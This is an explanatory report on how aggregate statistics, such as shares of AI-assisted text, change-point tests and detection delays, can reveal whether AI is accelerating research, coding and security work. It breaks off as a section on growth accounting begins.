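# Detecting AI-driven acceleration from aggregate rates

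## What can totals and rates reveal that single outputs cannot?

Artificial intelligence can speed up an activity without leaving a recognizable mark on its individual outputs. Programmers, scientists and people who break into computer systems all use large language models (systems such as ChatGPT and Claude, which generate text and code), and their results often look much as they would have without AI. Researchers therefore look for acceleration in totals and rates, such as the number of papers a field publishes each month, the yearly gain of new models on standard tests, and the number of newly disclosed software flaws. From these they try to work out whether the pace has changed and, if so, how much of the change AI caused. The answer also affects forecasts of AI progress. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote in the *International AI Safety Report* that progress up to 2030 could plausibly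 slow, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically, for instance if AI systems begin to speed up AI research.

It can be hard to tell from a single output whether AI produced it. A contributor to an open-source media player submitted a pull request (a proposed change to the code) that altered 95 files and added 8,770 lines. The maintainer closed it as probably AI-generated, and more than 240 users endorsed the maintainer's comment. The contributor replied that AI tools had only done autocompletion. None of the commits, the saved steps that make up the change, named an AI tool. *Agent or Human?* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the case and concludes that the evidence does not settle whether the code was AI-generated. If the maintainer had merged the change, a dataset that treats code as human-written unless it names an AI tool would have counted all of it as human-written.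 Security reports raise the same difficulty, since a flaw is the same whether a person or a model found it.

### Why signatures fail

A signature is a feature of a single output that shows AI helped make it. Code has the clearest signatures. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) describes the usual ones: a line such as "Generated with Claude Code" at the end of a commit message, an AI tool listed as co-author, and a pull request from the account of a coding agent (an AI system that does programming tasks largely by itself). A developer who asks a model for code and commits it personally leaves none of these.

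The marks also depend on software settings. Claude Code lets users replace its credit line with any text, Cursor lets them switch it off, and Microsoft changed the default for crediting its Copilot assistant in three consecutive releases of the Visual Studio Code editor. So the count of signed commits can rise or fall because a vendor changed a default, even if people use AI just as much. Labels of "human" work can also be wrong. Horikawa and colleagues report that in one widely used dataset, 5.0% of 6,618 pull requests labeled human contained explicit identifiers of an AI agent.

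People rework the code and prose that models produce. In one study, developers made further changes to 45.1% of Claude Code pull requests to fix bugs or match the project's conventions. *MixDetect* (2026) introduces a detector that scores AI editing word by word, and its score for an AI-generated text drops once a human has edited the text. The detector performs well, reaching 0.916 when sorting texts into human-written, AI-edited and AI-generated, on a scale where 1 means no missed cases and no false alarms. But it still makes errors, and an author it wrongly flags has no way to prove the mistake.

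Detectors do worse when the thing they look for is rare. Horikawa and colleagues gathered 7.8 million commits, removed the signatures, and tested detectors on a set in which agents had written 5.9% of the commits. Given one agent commit and one human commit, the best detector ranked the agent's commit as more likely to be an agent's about 86% of the time. But only 33.2% of the commits it flagged came from agents. In every 1,000 commits, it caught about 29 of the 59 written by agents and wrongly flagged about 59 written by humans. It relied mostly on the length of the message and the size of the change. The typical Claude Code message had 73 words, while the typical human message had 10. Among commits of similar size, two of the detectors picked out Claude Code's work only 54% and 60% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Developers also wrote longer messages and larger changes than before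 AI tools arrived, so a detector trained on old human work would mistake some new human work for AI's.

Security flaws provide even less evidence. Disclosed software vulnerabilities are publicly recorded in an international list called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). Most CVE records list no tool, and Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) found in *SoK* that only 43% of the 2026 records list any finder, with fewer than 3% listing an AI system.

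### Level, rate and acceleration

An invented example helps define the terms that any argument from totals needs. A software team merges 100 changes in its first year and 10% more in each of the next three, then adopts an AI tool. The table shows three ways the following two years could go.

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old trend continues | 100 | 110 | 121 | 133 | 146 | 161 |
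| One-time jump | 100 | 110 | 121 | 133 | 160 | 176 |
| Acceleration | 100 | 110 | 121 | 133 | 160 | 192 |

The level is the figure for a given year, such as 133 changes in year 4. The growth rate is the percentage change from the previous year, here 10%. Acceleration is a rise in the growth rate, as in the bottom row, where it goes from 10% to 20%. In the middle row, the level jumps once and growth then returns to 10%. Both rows reach 160 in year 5, so an observer at the end of that year cannot yet tell a lasting rise in the growth rate from a one-time jump in the level.

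Detection means showing that a rate has changed by more than noise would explain. If the team's growth had swung between 2% and 18% in earlier years, one year at 20% would be weak evidence of a change. Attribution means estimating how much of a detected change AI caused. In year 5 the team merged 14 more changes than the old trend predicts, but it may also have hired people. If the new staff account for 6 of the 14, the AI tool accounts for at most 8, and a habit of splitting work into smaller changes could explain those.

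Uplift is the factor by which AI multiplies the effective work of the people who use it. Suppose the team, new staff included, merged 160 changes with the tool and would have merged 152 without it. The uplift is then 160/152, or about 1.05. A constant uplift raises a series like this one once but does not change its growth rate afterward. With no hiring and no other cause, uplift would have to keep rising to produce the bottom row, from about 1.09 in year 5 to 1.19 in year 6.

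Analysts usually measure AI progress with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. New models soon come close to full marks on old benchmarks, so analysts combine many benchmarks into a capability index, a single score that allows comparison between models from different years. Gains on such an index also depend on computing power. Training compute is the computation used to train a model, and experiment compute is what researchers use to test ideas. A company that doubles both may well progress faster without any help from AI. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that the existing data on how far AI has automated AI research consist mainly of benchmark scores, which may not reflect what happens inside companies. They want companies to also track how many researchers they have and how they divide their compute.

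A monthly count of published CVE records lags behind the discovery of the flaws. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) explains that a vendor reserves a CVE identifier once it has accepted a report or confirmed a flaw. The public learns of the flaw only later.

### Estimating a share without identifying its members

The errors that spoil a verdict on one text matter much less for a large body of texts. Suppose a word occurs *h* times per thousand words when people write alone and *a* times per thousand when a model writes. Let *s* be the share of the whole corpus that came from the model. The word's frequency in the corpus, *p*, is then a weighted average of the two:

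p = (1 − s)h + sa

Rearranging gives the share:

s = (p − h) / (a − h)

With *h* = 1, *a* = 11 and *p* = 3, the share is 2/10, or 20%. In a corpus of a million words, this word appears 3,000 times. People wrote 800 of those occurrences and the model wrote 2,200, but reading a single sentence would not show which of them wrote it. A larger corpus makes the estimate of *p* almost exact, but *h* and *a* remain uncertain, and the share changes considerably with them. If human writers had come to use the word 1.5 times per thousand words, the share would be 16%. If models used it only 6 times per thousand, the share would be 40%.

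The same formula corrects for a detector's errors. A flag takes the place of the word, *h* becomes the false-alarm rate, and *a* becomes the rate at which the detector catches real cases. The commit detector flagged about 8.8% of all commits, with a false-alarm rate of about 6.3% on human commits and a catch rate of 49.7%. The formula returns 5.9%, the true share of agent commits, even though two-thirds of the flags were wrong. This match is guaranteed because the error rates come from the same commits. An estimate of the false-alarm rate that was one percentage point too low would give about 8%, and one that was a point too high would give under 4%. The total is therefore informative only to the extent that error rates measured on one set of commits also hold for the set being studied.

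Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, applied the mixture idea to the peer reviews that researchers write for AI conferences. For the human side they took reviews from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. For the AI side they gave a model the conferences' own reviewing instructions and had it write reviews. They measured how often each adjective appears on either side, and used these frequencies to compute P(x), the probability of a sentence x if a person wrote it, and Q(x), its probability if a model did. The estimated share α is the value that makes the actual reviews most probable, which means the value that maximizes

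L(α) = Σ log((1 − α)P(x) + αQ(x))

over all sentences. They tested the procedure on artificial mixtures with a known share before using it on the real reviews, and at no point did they classify a single document. The result was that models had written or substantially modified between 6.5% and 16.9% of the text, depending on the conference. The share rose in the last three days before deadlines, and reviews for the *Nature* family of journals showed no significant sign of AI use.

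The weak point is *a*, because estimating it requires guessing which model reviewers used and what they typed into it. Two studies of this type examined the same abstracts from early 2024 and produced estimates of 35% and 18%.

*Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues, 2025) estimates how many abstracts were written with a model's help without classifying any single abstract. It adapts a method from epidemiology. Death certificates missed many victims of COVID-19, so statisticians compared all deaths in a pandemic year with the number expected from earlier years, and called the difference excess mortality. Kobak and colleagues applied the same method to words in more than 15 million biomedical abstracts. They extrapolated each word's frequency linearly from 2021 and 2022 to 2024 and compared the result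 with the observed frequency. "Delves" appeared 28 times as often as expected. The share of abstracts containing the common word "potential" was 5.2 percentage points higher than expected, which suggests that at least 5.2% of abstracts had passed through a model. Two sets of marker words, chosen in different ways, gave lower bounds of 13.6% and 13.4%, so the paper puts the overall lower bound at 13.5%.

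For comparison, the pandemic produced 190 excess words in 2021, nearly all of them about its subject matter, such as "respiratory". The 454 excess words of 2024 were nearly all style words, and two thirds of those were verbs. A new research topic does not change style in this way, so AI is the likelier cause.

### The estimates of 2025 and 2026

The floor turned out to lie far below the ceiling. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, start from the same mixture formula but let the frequencies stand for the share of documents that contain a word. No share can exceed 1, so *a* cannot either, and therefore

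s ≥ (p − h) / (1 − h)

The word "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts in December 2025, against an expected 33%. The gap implies that at least 17% of abstracts involved AI, and dividing it by 0.67, the share expected to lack the word, raises that lower bound to 25%. Pooling marker words until nearly every AI-assisted text would contain at least one brings the lower bound close to the true share. For 2024, this gave 31% of abstracts, more than double the 13.5% from the earlier method. For December 2025, it gave 68% of abstracts and 89% of full papers.

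The figure for full papers may be inflated by their length. Saad and Ting (2026), in *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance*, ran this kind of estimator on the full text of astronomy papers and got 47% for 2025. They got 51% when they ran it on ten words that language models aren't expected to favor, such as "galaxy" and "redshift". Papers had grown longer, and a longer paper is more likely to contain any given word at least once. Holzwarth and colleagues had partly guarded against this by repeating their estimate on random 255-word passages, which gave December 2025 shares of 68% for discussion sections and 32% for methods sections. The share for whole papers should be higher, because a paper counts as assisted if a model was used on any part of it, but the passage estimates are firmer evidence.

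Saad and Ting instead counted words per unit of text, and took *a* from 392 papers that disclose using a model. By 2025 the marker words were 2.6 times as frequent as before, an excess of 1.6. Their simplest estimate divides that by the excess in the disclosed papers, which gives 61% as the share of papers with a trace of model use. A fuller statistical model gives 54% for 2025 and 87% for the first half of 2026. Only 0.81% of the 2025 papers disclose any use, about one for every 66 that carry a trace.

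The estimate depends on how often astronomers would use these words today if nobody used a model, which no one can observe any longer. Assuming that the slow rise from before 2020 continued gives 54%. Assuming that the rise stopped in 2020 raises it by up to 26 percentage points.

The markers also fade. Saad and Ting estimate that assisted papers used them at 3.5 times the background rate in 2023 and at 1.5 times in 2026, as authors learned to remove the telltale words. In the invented example, if *a* falls from 11 to 6 while *p* stays at 3, the share of AI text has doubled from 20% to 40%, but an observer who still uses 11 reports no change. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) estimated in *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* that by late 2024 about 18% of the text in financial consumer complaints was AI-assisted, as was up to 24% in corporate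 press releases and nearly 14% in United Nations press releases. Growth seemed to have leveled off during 2024, and they could not tell whether adoption had stalled or AI use had become harder to detect. In scientific papers, at least, AI use did not level off afterwards.

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, sampled 5.1 million pages from 2019 to 2026. They corrected two detectors for false alarms and missed cases, with separate error rates for different languages and kinds of site. They estimated how often the detectors raise false alarms using pages from before 2022, when AI text was rare. They put the share of pages with AI-generated or AI-edited text at about 24% in August 2026. That share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025 and has risen by 8.1 points a year since then, so its growth in points per year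 has accelerated. The difference, 3.6 points before rounding, has a 95% interval of 3.3 to 3.9, so detector error as they model it does not explain the acceleration.

### Use is not speed

That series shows the spread of AI text accelerating. The mixture formula cannot show whether anyone writes, publishes or discovers faster, because *s* is a share and doesn't measure time or effort. A field could go from no AI-assisted papers in 2022 to mostly AI-assisted papers in 2025 and still publish 100,000 papers in each year. Conversely, a model that helps with code or ideas may save months of work and leave no trace in the prose. In Saad and Ting's sample, almost all authors who disclose AI use mention grammar, clarity or language editing, which are not the slow part of astronomy.

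In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 2.5 million full-text papers from 2015 to 2025 and found 796 words whose use surged after 2022. Yet the variety of vocabulary within papers, the density of technical terms and the way computer scientists organize a paper mostly followed their earlier trends. The number of papers grew faster after 2022 in computer science and physics, which the researchers associate with language models. Biomedical output also rose sharply in 2023, most visibly in Asia, just as use of the 796 words surged. The researchers think this rise was probably a rebound from a slowdown in 2022 that followed the pandemic's disruption of research, although the word counts and the 2023 total alone would have suggested that AI caused it.

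Their data cannot rule out that AI helped some biomedical researchers work faster, since a rebound and a real gain could occur in the same year. Separating the two requires either output figures that go back far enough to show the earlier pace, or an experiment that times people on the same task with and without AI.

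## How is a real change of pace told apart from noise?

Output figures vary from month to month even when the underlying pace stays the same. Even a long record therefore gives the earlier pace only within a margin of error, and a run of good months can look like a speed-up. Economists and climate scientists developed many of the methods for telling a real change from noise, because they have argued for decades about whether productivity growth and global warming have changed speed. Even with records much longer than most series on AI, they have drawn opposite conclusions from nearly the same data.

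### Kinks and steps

The simplest model of a speed-up is a straight line that bends once:

y = a + b·t + d·max(0, t − T) + noise

Here y is the series, t is time, a is the starting level and b is the slope, or the gain per period. T is the change point. The term max(0, t − T) is zero until T and then counts the periods since T, so the slope changes from b to b + d. A speed-up is detected when d is larger than noise would plausibly produce. If a quantity grows by a percentage, y should be its logarithm, because steady percentage growth is a straight line in logarithms. In the invented software team, growth rose from 10% to 20% a year, so b is about 0.095 and d is about 0.087.

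A one-time jump needs a different model:

y = a + b·t + c·step(t − T) + noise

The step term is 0 until T and 1 afterward. After a step, the series stays a constant c above its old trend. After a kink, the gap is d in the first period, 2d in the second and 3d in the third. In the team's case c is about 0.089, almost the same as d, so an observer could not tell a step from a kink in year 5.

### Testing a finished series

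Suppose an analyst has 24 monthly figures and suspects that the pace changed when a particular AI tool came out in month 12. The Chow test, which the economist Gregory Chow published in 1960, fits the series with and without the break. Both fits use least squares, which picks the coefficients that make the total squared gap between line and data as small as possible. Call that total S₀ for the straight line and S₁ for the line with the break. S₁ is never larger than S₀, because an extra coefficient can only improve the fit. The test statistic measures whether the improvement is larger than noise would give:

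F = ((S₀ − S₁)/q) / (S₁/(n − p))

Here q is the number of extra coefficients, n the number of observations and p the number of coefficients in the larger model. If S₀ is 12 and S₁ is 9.5, with 24 observations and three coefficients in the larger model, one of them extra (d), then F is 2.5/(9.5/21), or about 5.5. When the pace has not changed, F exceeds 4.3 only 5% of the time in a series of this length, so the analyst would conclude at the 5% level that the pace changed.

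The Chow test can give a significant result even when the break is put at the wrong date. In *Lectures on Structural Change*, Zivot (2003) ran the test on 200 simulated observations in which one regression coefficient tripled halfway through. F was 374 at the true date, but it was also 11 a quarter of the way through and 17.6 three quarters of the way through, both far above the critical value of about 3. A significant F at a model's release date therefore suggests that the pace changed at some point, perhaps long before or after the release, which is one reason to test placebo dates as well.

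The Chow test also assumes that the break date was chosen without using the series. If the analyst picked month 12 because the chart seems to bend there, noise had many chances to produce a bend, and the test allows for only one. Twenty independent tests at the 5% level produce at least one false alarm 64% of the time. The rate for twenty neighboring dates is lower because they split the data in almost the same way, but it is still well above 5%.

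In 1960 Richard Quandt proposed computing F for every candidate date and keeping the largest value. In 1993 Donald Andrews worked out how large that maximum gets by chance. For one coefficient in a long series, Zivot gives a critical value of 8.85 for the Quandt-Andrews test, against 3.84 for a date known in advance. Those values assume that the explanatory variables do not themselves trend. When the search is for a kink in a trend, the threshold is lower, roughly 6.4 in a long series, because moving the kink by a month or two barely changes the fit. On the same 24 figures, the analyst's 5.5 is significant if the date was known in advance but not if it was found by searching.

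The date with the largest F is also the estimate of T. *Change point detection in ERA5 ground temperature time series* (2025) finds a clear break in the average land temperature from 1950 to 2021. It fits two lines to the data and plots the fitting error against each possible break year. The plot is roughly a V with its lowest point between 1976 and 1980, so no other period is a plausible candidate. The slope changes there from −0.27 to 3.03 degrees Celsius per century. With a small d, the plot has a much shallower minimum, and many dates fit about equally well.

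Andrews recommended leaving out the first and last 15% of the series when searching for a break whose date is unknown, because almost any line can fit the few points at either end. In ten years of monthly data, this means the search can't place a break in the latest 18 months, which for AI are often the months that matter most. In *Current Trends in the Analysis of Canadian Productivity Growth*, van Norden (2010) simulated the effect of searching closer to the end. In series of about 650 months without any break, a test meant to raise false alarms 5% of the time raised them 5.9% of the time with the usual 15% margin and 8.6% of the time with a 5% margin. With only 120 months, the rate was about 9% even with a 20% margin.

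Some findings remain significant after this correction. Hansen (2001), in *The New Econometrics of Structural Change*, found a break in the productivity of US durable-goods manufacturing when he searched to within 5% of the end of his series. He put the probability of so strong a result without a break at 0.16%. Van Norden's simulation raised it to 0.97%, so chance is still an unlikely explanation. For recent breaks, van Norden prefers a later test by Andrews, which compares the newest forecast errors with earlier ones. That test can be used close to the end of a series, but it also reacts when the series only becomes noisier.

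A series can change pace more than once, so in 1998 Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended the search to several breaks. Their method finds the best dates for one break, two breaks and so on, and accepts an additional break only if it improves the fit by more than a search over noise would. According to van Norden, the economist Luca Benati noted that such tests find surprisingly little evidence of change in productivity growth, and took this as a sign that the growth rate drifts gradually rather than breaking.

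Another way to choose is to give every model a score that rewards fit and charges for complexity. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) is

BIC = n·ln(S/n) + p·ln(n)

and the model with the lowest value wins. In the 24-month example, adding the kink lowers the first term by 24·ln(12/9.5), or 5.6. Each extra coefficient costs ln(24), or 3.2. If the analyst counts only d, the kink wins. If the analyst also counts T, because the data chose it, the cost is 6.4 and the straight line wins. The criterion thus agrees with the two F tests here, and it can compare models that are not special cases of one another, such as a step and a smooth curve. It still assumes that the analyst has described the noise correctly.

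### Watching a series as it arrives

Someone who follows AI progress gets new figures every month and wants an alarm soon after a change. Rerunning the Chow or Quandt-Andrews test with each new figure gives noise another chance every time. The cumulative sum method, or CUSUM, avoids this by setting its threshold for continuous use from the start. The statistician E. S. Page proposed it in 1954 for quality control in industry. Each month the observer takes the difference between the actual figure and the one the old trend predicts, divides it by the usual size of such differences, and calls the result z. The running total is

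Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ − k)

and the alarm goes off when S exceeds a threshold h. The allowance k, often 0.5, makes the total drift back to zero while the old trend holds. Take k = 0.5, h = 4 and seven errors of 0.2, −0.4, 1.3, 0.9, 1.6, 1.1 and 1.9. The total runs 0, 0, 0.8, 1.2, 2.3, 2.9 and 4.3, and the alarm goes off in the seventh month. None of the seven errors is significant alone, since a single z would have to pass 1.96.

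A higher threshold means fewer false alarms and later true ones. For independent, normally distributed errors and k = 0.5, a standard approximation gives these averages:

| Threshold h | Periods between false alarms | Periods to catch a lasting shift of one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 119 | 6.4 |
| 4 | 338 | 8.3 |
| 5 | 938 | 10.3 |

Each extra point on the threshold adds about two periods of delay and makes false alarms nearly three times rarer. At h = 3, a single monthly series gives a false alarm about every 119 months, or ten years, so an observer who tracks 50 unrelated series will get one about every ten weeks. At h = 5, the same observer gets one about every 19 months.

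Bayesian online change-point detection gives a probability where CUSUM gives an alarm. Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, track the run length, which is the number of periods since the last change. Before seeing the data, the user states how often changes happen. If they happen once every λ periods on average, the chance of one in any period is H = 1/λ. When a new figure x arrives, the method updates the probability of every possible run length in three steps:

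1. For each run length r, compute π(r), the probability of x given the data in that run.
2. Let each run continue, with weight P(r)·π(r)·(1 − H), or end, with weight P(r)·π(r)·H. Add up the weights of all the runs that end to get the weight of a run length of zero.
3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they become probabilities again.

Suppose λ is 100 months, so the chance that the pace changed last month is 1%. Three new figures, each eight times as probable under a new pace as under the old one, raise the odds of a change from 0.01 to 0.08, then 0.65, then 5.2. The probability of a change is then 84%, ignoring the small chance of a further change. With λ at 1,000 months, the same three figures would give only 34%, and a fourth would be needed to reach 80%. λ therefore has the same role as the threshold h. Adams and MacKay set it at 250 trading days for stock returns and 1,000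 weeks for coal-mining disasters. There have been too few known changes of pace in AI progress to estimate λ, so its value largely reflects the user's prior opinion.

Their basic model assumes that figures within a run scatter around a constant level. An observer can apply it to month-on-month growth rates, or replace it with a model that includes a trend, since the recursion works with any model that yields π(r).

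### How long detection takes

The delay has a simple formula when the old trend and the date T are known and the noise is independent from period to period. Subtract the old trend from each new figure. What remains in the jth period after T is d·j plus noise with standard deviation s. The least-squares estimate of d is the sum of j times these remainders, divided by the sum of j². Its standard error, the typical distance between estimate and truth, is s divided by the square root of 1² + 2² + … + n². That sum is close to n³/3, so

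standard error of d ≈ s·√(3/n³)

An estimate is significant at the 5% level when it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. To clear that bar 80% of the time, the true d must be another 0.84 standard errors higher, or 2.8 in all. Setting d equal to 2.8·s·√(3/n³) and solving for n gives

n ≈ 2.9·(s/d)^(2/3)

If the slope rises by a quarter of the noise per period (d/s = 0.25), n is 2.9 × 2.5, or about 7 periods. If it rises by a tenth of the noise, n is about 13. A CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 4 has a similar delay. With d/s = 0.25 and no noise, its total first passes 4 in the eighth period.

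The cube keeps these detection times short. The gap between the new trend and the old one widens every period, so late observations count for much more than early ones. A one-time jump leaves a constant gap, so detecting it takes (2.8·s/c)² periods, or about 126 for a jump a quarter the size of the noise. Small one-time gains from AI are therefore much harder to detect than small lasting changes in growth.

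For the software team, d is 0.087 a year. If its yearly output scatters around the trend by about 5%, two years are enough to detect the doubling of its growth rate. If the scatter is 20%, detection takes five years.

### Why the wait is usually longer

The formula's conditions rarely hold. The table shows approximately how the two cases change when one condition fails at a time and when three fail together.

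| Conditions | d/s = 0.25 | d/s = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Date and old trend known, independent noise | 7 | 13 |
| Date unknown | 8 | 15 |
| Noise with an autocorrelation of 0.5 | 10 | 19 |
| Only 24 periods of data from before the change | 10 | 30 |
| A jump at T is possible as well as a kink | 12 | 21 |
| Unknown date, autocorrelation and 24 earlier periods together | 23 | over 200 |

Not knowing the date of the change lengthens the wait relatively little, since it only raises the critical value. Telling acceleration from a one-time gain requires allowing for a jump, which lengthens the wait by about 60% in both cases. The wait grows more because the analyst can no longer treat the first gap above the old trend as evidence of a new slope.

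Autocorrelation means that a figure above trend tends to be followed by another above trend, and such runs look like changes of slope. If φ is the correlation between one period's noise and the next, autocorrelation multiplies the time needed to detect a trend by about [(1 + φ)/(1 − φ)]^(1/3), which is 1.44 for φ = 0.5. Weatherhead, Reinsel and colleagues (1998) derived this factor for environmental records in *Factors affecting the detection of trends*. With noise of 10%, they calculate that a trend of 5% per decade takes 16.3 years to detect if the noise is independent and 23.4 years if φ is 0.5. The detection time is also uncertain because φ has to be estimated. For an ozone record with an expected detection time of 14 years, they find that estimating φ from two years of data gives a range of 9 to 20 years.

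An analyst who ignores autocorrelation will also report changes that did not happen. *Changepoint Detection As Model Selection* (2026) examines an apparent surge in global warming that is not significant once the analysis allows for autocorrelation in the noise (φ is about 0.53). A line with a bend at 2015 rises by about 0.015 degrees Celsius a year before that date and 0.021 degrees a year after it, but the surge would have to be at least 55% larger to be detectable.

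Series on AI models are autocorrelated by construction. An index of the best available model stays flat until a new model sets a record, so a daily version has 365 values a year but only as much information as there were records. If four models a year set a record, a period in the formula is a quarter, so 7 periods last almost two years and 13 last more than three. More frequent releases can also mechanically look like faster progress, so Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) interpolates between record-setting models in one version of its data.

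Few records on AI go back far enough to fix the old trend precisely. If n₀ is the wait with a perfectly known trend and m is the number of periods observed before the change, the wait n satisfies

1/n + 1/m = 1/n₀

With n₀ = 7 and m = 24, n is about 10. If m is no larger than n₀, no amount of later data will give the test 80% power, because later data don't reduce the uncertainty about the old slope. This explains the last row of the table. An unknown change date and autocorrelation together raise n₀ for the slower change to about 22, nearly as large as a baseline of 24. Yearly data have the same problem. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025) measure AI progress over several decades in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* and note that even decades of autocorrelated annual figures are a small sample.

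Changes in how people measure a series lengthen the wait further. Weatherhead and colleagues found that a sudden shift in level, for example from a new instrument, can raise the number of years needed by 50% or more. Microsoft's changes to Copilot's default credit line would cause such a shift in a count of signed commits. Revisions of old figures can be worse. In the Canadian productivity data, van Norden found strong evidence of a break in the first half of 1999, which lasted until a revision of the output figures in May 2002 erased it. In other years, revisions created evidence of a break where the original figures had shown none.

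Changes of pace have taken years to detect. *On detection of turnaround and recovery in trend for ozone* (2002) estimates that a change in the ozone trend over the middle latitudes takes 7 to 8 years to detect. Economists now date a speed-up in US productivity to the middle of the 1990s, but their estimates of long-run growth barely moved until 1999 and then rose sharply in 2000. In van Norden's simulations, if productivity growth in Canada doubled from 1.4% to 2.8% a year, his test would have an even chance of detecting the change after about six quarters. If growth rose only to 2.1%, reaching the same chance would take about five years. Both figures assume that the analyst tests the correct date.

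An observer who accepts many false alarms can detect a change of pace quickly. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 benchmarks into one capability index and simulated a sudden doubling in the pace of AI progress. They fitted a line with one kink, estimating its date from the data, and raised an alarm when the later slope exceeded the earlier one by a set ratio. When noise was moderate and every model improved faster, the alarm came within two to three months. But it also went off in 38% of simulated histories with no acceleration, and in up to 54% with some settings. Ho and colleagues recommend the method for flagging cases to investigate and say it needs to be used with other evidence.

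Their simulations partly match the formula above. Raising the noise eightfold made the delay 4.1 times as long on average, and the formula predicts 4 (8^(2/3)). But the size of the speed-up made little difference. By the formula, a fourfold acceleration should have about half the delay of a twofold one, because its d is three times as large. One likely reason for the mismatch is that many of the fastest detections are alarms that noise would have set off anyway.

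### Smooth curves that pass for breaks

All these tests assume that any change in pace happened at a particular date, but the pace may instead rise a little every month. The logarithm of such a series curves steadily upward, which means the series grows faster than exponentially. Vera-Valdés (2026), in *Detecting acceleration in global mean temperature using supralinear trends*, proves that with enough data a break test will reject a constant rate for such a series and report a break date, even though there was no abrupt change on that date.

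If an analyst fits a straight line to a quadratic curve, whose slope rises by the same amount each period, adding one kink to the line removes 15/16 of the squared error. The best place for the kink is exactly the middle of the observed period, so an analyst with data from 2016 to 2024 would date the break to 2020. With data to 2026, the same analyst would date it to 2021. A real kink stays where it is as data accumulate, so a break date that keeps moving forward suggests a curve.

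Vera-Valdés tests for acceleration by adding a curved term to the straight-line trend, either t² or t·log(t), which bends more gently. If the term's coefficient is zero, the rate is constant. A significant positive coefficient shows acceleration without any claim about when it began. Autocorrelation makes the usual critical value of 1.96 for the coefficient's t-statistic too low, and the right value in simulations is 2.5 to 2.6. Both versions show significant acceleration in all five major temperature datasets from 1970 to 2025, after adjustment for El Niño and solar activity.

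He then asked when an observer could first have detected the acceleration. He ran the test for every month from 1990 to 2025 and raised the threshold to keep the chance of any false alarm across all 432 tests at 5%. With the t·log(t) version, acceleration became detectable in mid-2023 in one dataset, in late 2023 in another and in mid-2024 in a third. In the other two it was still not detectable at the end of 2025. All five measure global temperature, so the choice of dataset alone moved the date by two years or more. Someone who reruns a test with each new AI model also needs a higher threshold to account for the repeated testing.

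A test can show that the pace rose without showing the shape of the rise. After removing the straight-line part, the two curves Vera-Valdés used have a correlation of 0.97, so they are hard to distinguish using the data. When he estimated the shape from the data, the estimates ranged so widely that one reached the limit he had set. Similarly, Epoch AI compared eight curves on measures of AI capability and found that several smooth ones fit about as well as a break. Forecasts from such curves diverge quickly after the last observation. The curves also suggest different causes. A kink suggests an event at a particular date, such as a new training method, while a smooth curve suggests a cause that grows, such as AI tools that do a little more of the work every month.

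### Acceleration depends on the scale

A team that merges 100, 110, 120 and 130 changes in successive years gains a steady 10 a year, but its growth rate falls from 10% to 8.3%. If it instead merges 100, 110, 121 and 133, its growth rate stays at about 10%, but its yearly gain rises from 10 to 12. The first series is a straight line when plotted as raw counts, and the second is straight when plotted as logarithms. A kinked line fitted to the raw counts of the second series will therefore be steeper in the later years, but one fitted to the logarithms won't. Logarithms are usually the better choice for counts of papers, commits or vulnerabilities, because these tend to grow in proportion to their size.

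Benchmark scores have no such natural scale. Ho and colleagues model the score of an AI model on a benchmark as

score = σ(α·(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty, α a slope for that benchmark, and σ the S-shaped function that turns any number into a fraction between 0 and 1. Suppose capability rises by the same amount every year, so that α·(C − D) goes from −4 to 3 in steps of 1. The scores are then 2%, 5%, 12%, 27%, 50%, 73%, 88% and 95%. After five years an analyst who looks only at the scores would report an acceleration, and after eight a slowdown, while capability rose at the same pace throughout. Douglas and Verstyuk make a related point about long-run measures of AI. Image and language benchmarks have a ceiling and cannot grow forever, while chess ratings measure performance relative to other players and have none.

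Converting scores into a capability index corrects for the S-shape, but the index still depends on its makers' choices. Multiplying every value by the same constant, or adding the same constant to every value, doesn't affect whether the index shows acceleration, because the slopes before and after a change of pace keep the same ratio. Stretching some parts of the scale more than others does affect it. If an index gains 10 points a year and its makers decide to count each point above 100 double, the line becomes twice as steep at 100. The choice of benchmarks can have the same effect less openly. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that splitting one benchmark into two would double its weight in their index, even though the questions stay the same.

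One way to give the scale a meaning is to tie it to something people can measure independently. Ho and colleagues relate their index to the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes humans, that an AI model completes at a given success rate. The relation they fitted is

time horizon = exp(3.69·C − 4.58)

with an R² of 0.85, meaning that the index accounts for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. By their estimate the best models gain 0.55 index points a year. That is a straight line on the index and a 7.6-fold rise in the time horizon each year. A model that handles one-hour tasks would be followed a year later by one that handles tasks of 7.6 hours, and after another year by one that handles tasks of 58 hours. The yearly gain in hours goes from about 7 to 50, while the growth rate, which is what acceleration refers to here, does not change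 at all.

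## How does growth accounting estimate AI's contribution?

A statistical test can show that a company's models are improving faster, but not how much of the change came from extra researchers and computers. Economists faced the same problem in explaining why countries grow richer, and they developed growth accounting to address it. They estimate how much growth the measured inputs should have produced and subtract that from actual growth. In AI research, the help that researchers get from AI ends up in the remainder, along with everything else that nobody measured.

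### Solow's decomposition

In 1957 the economist Robert Solow described the output of an economy with the formula

Y = A·K^α·L^(1−α)

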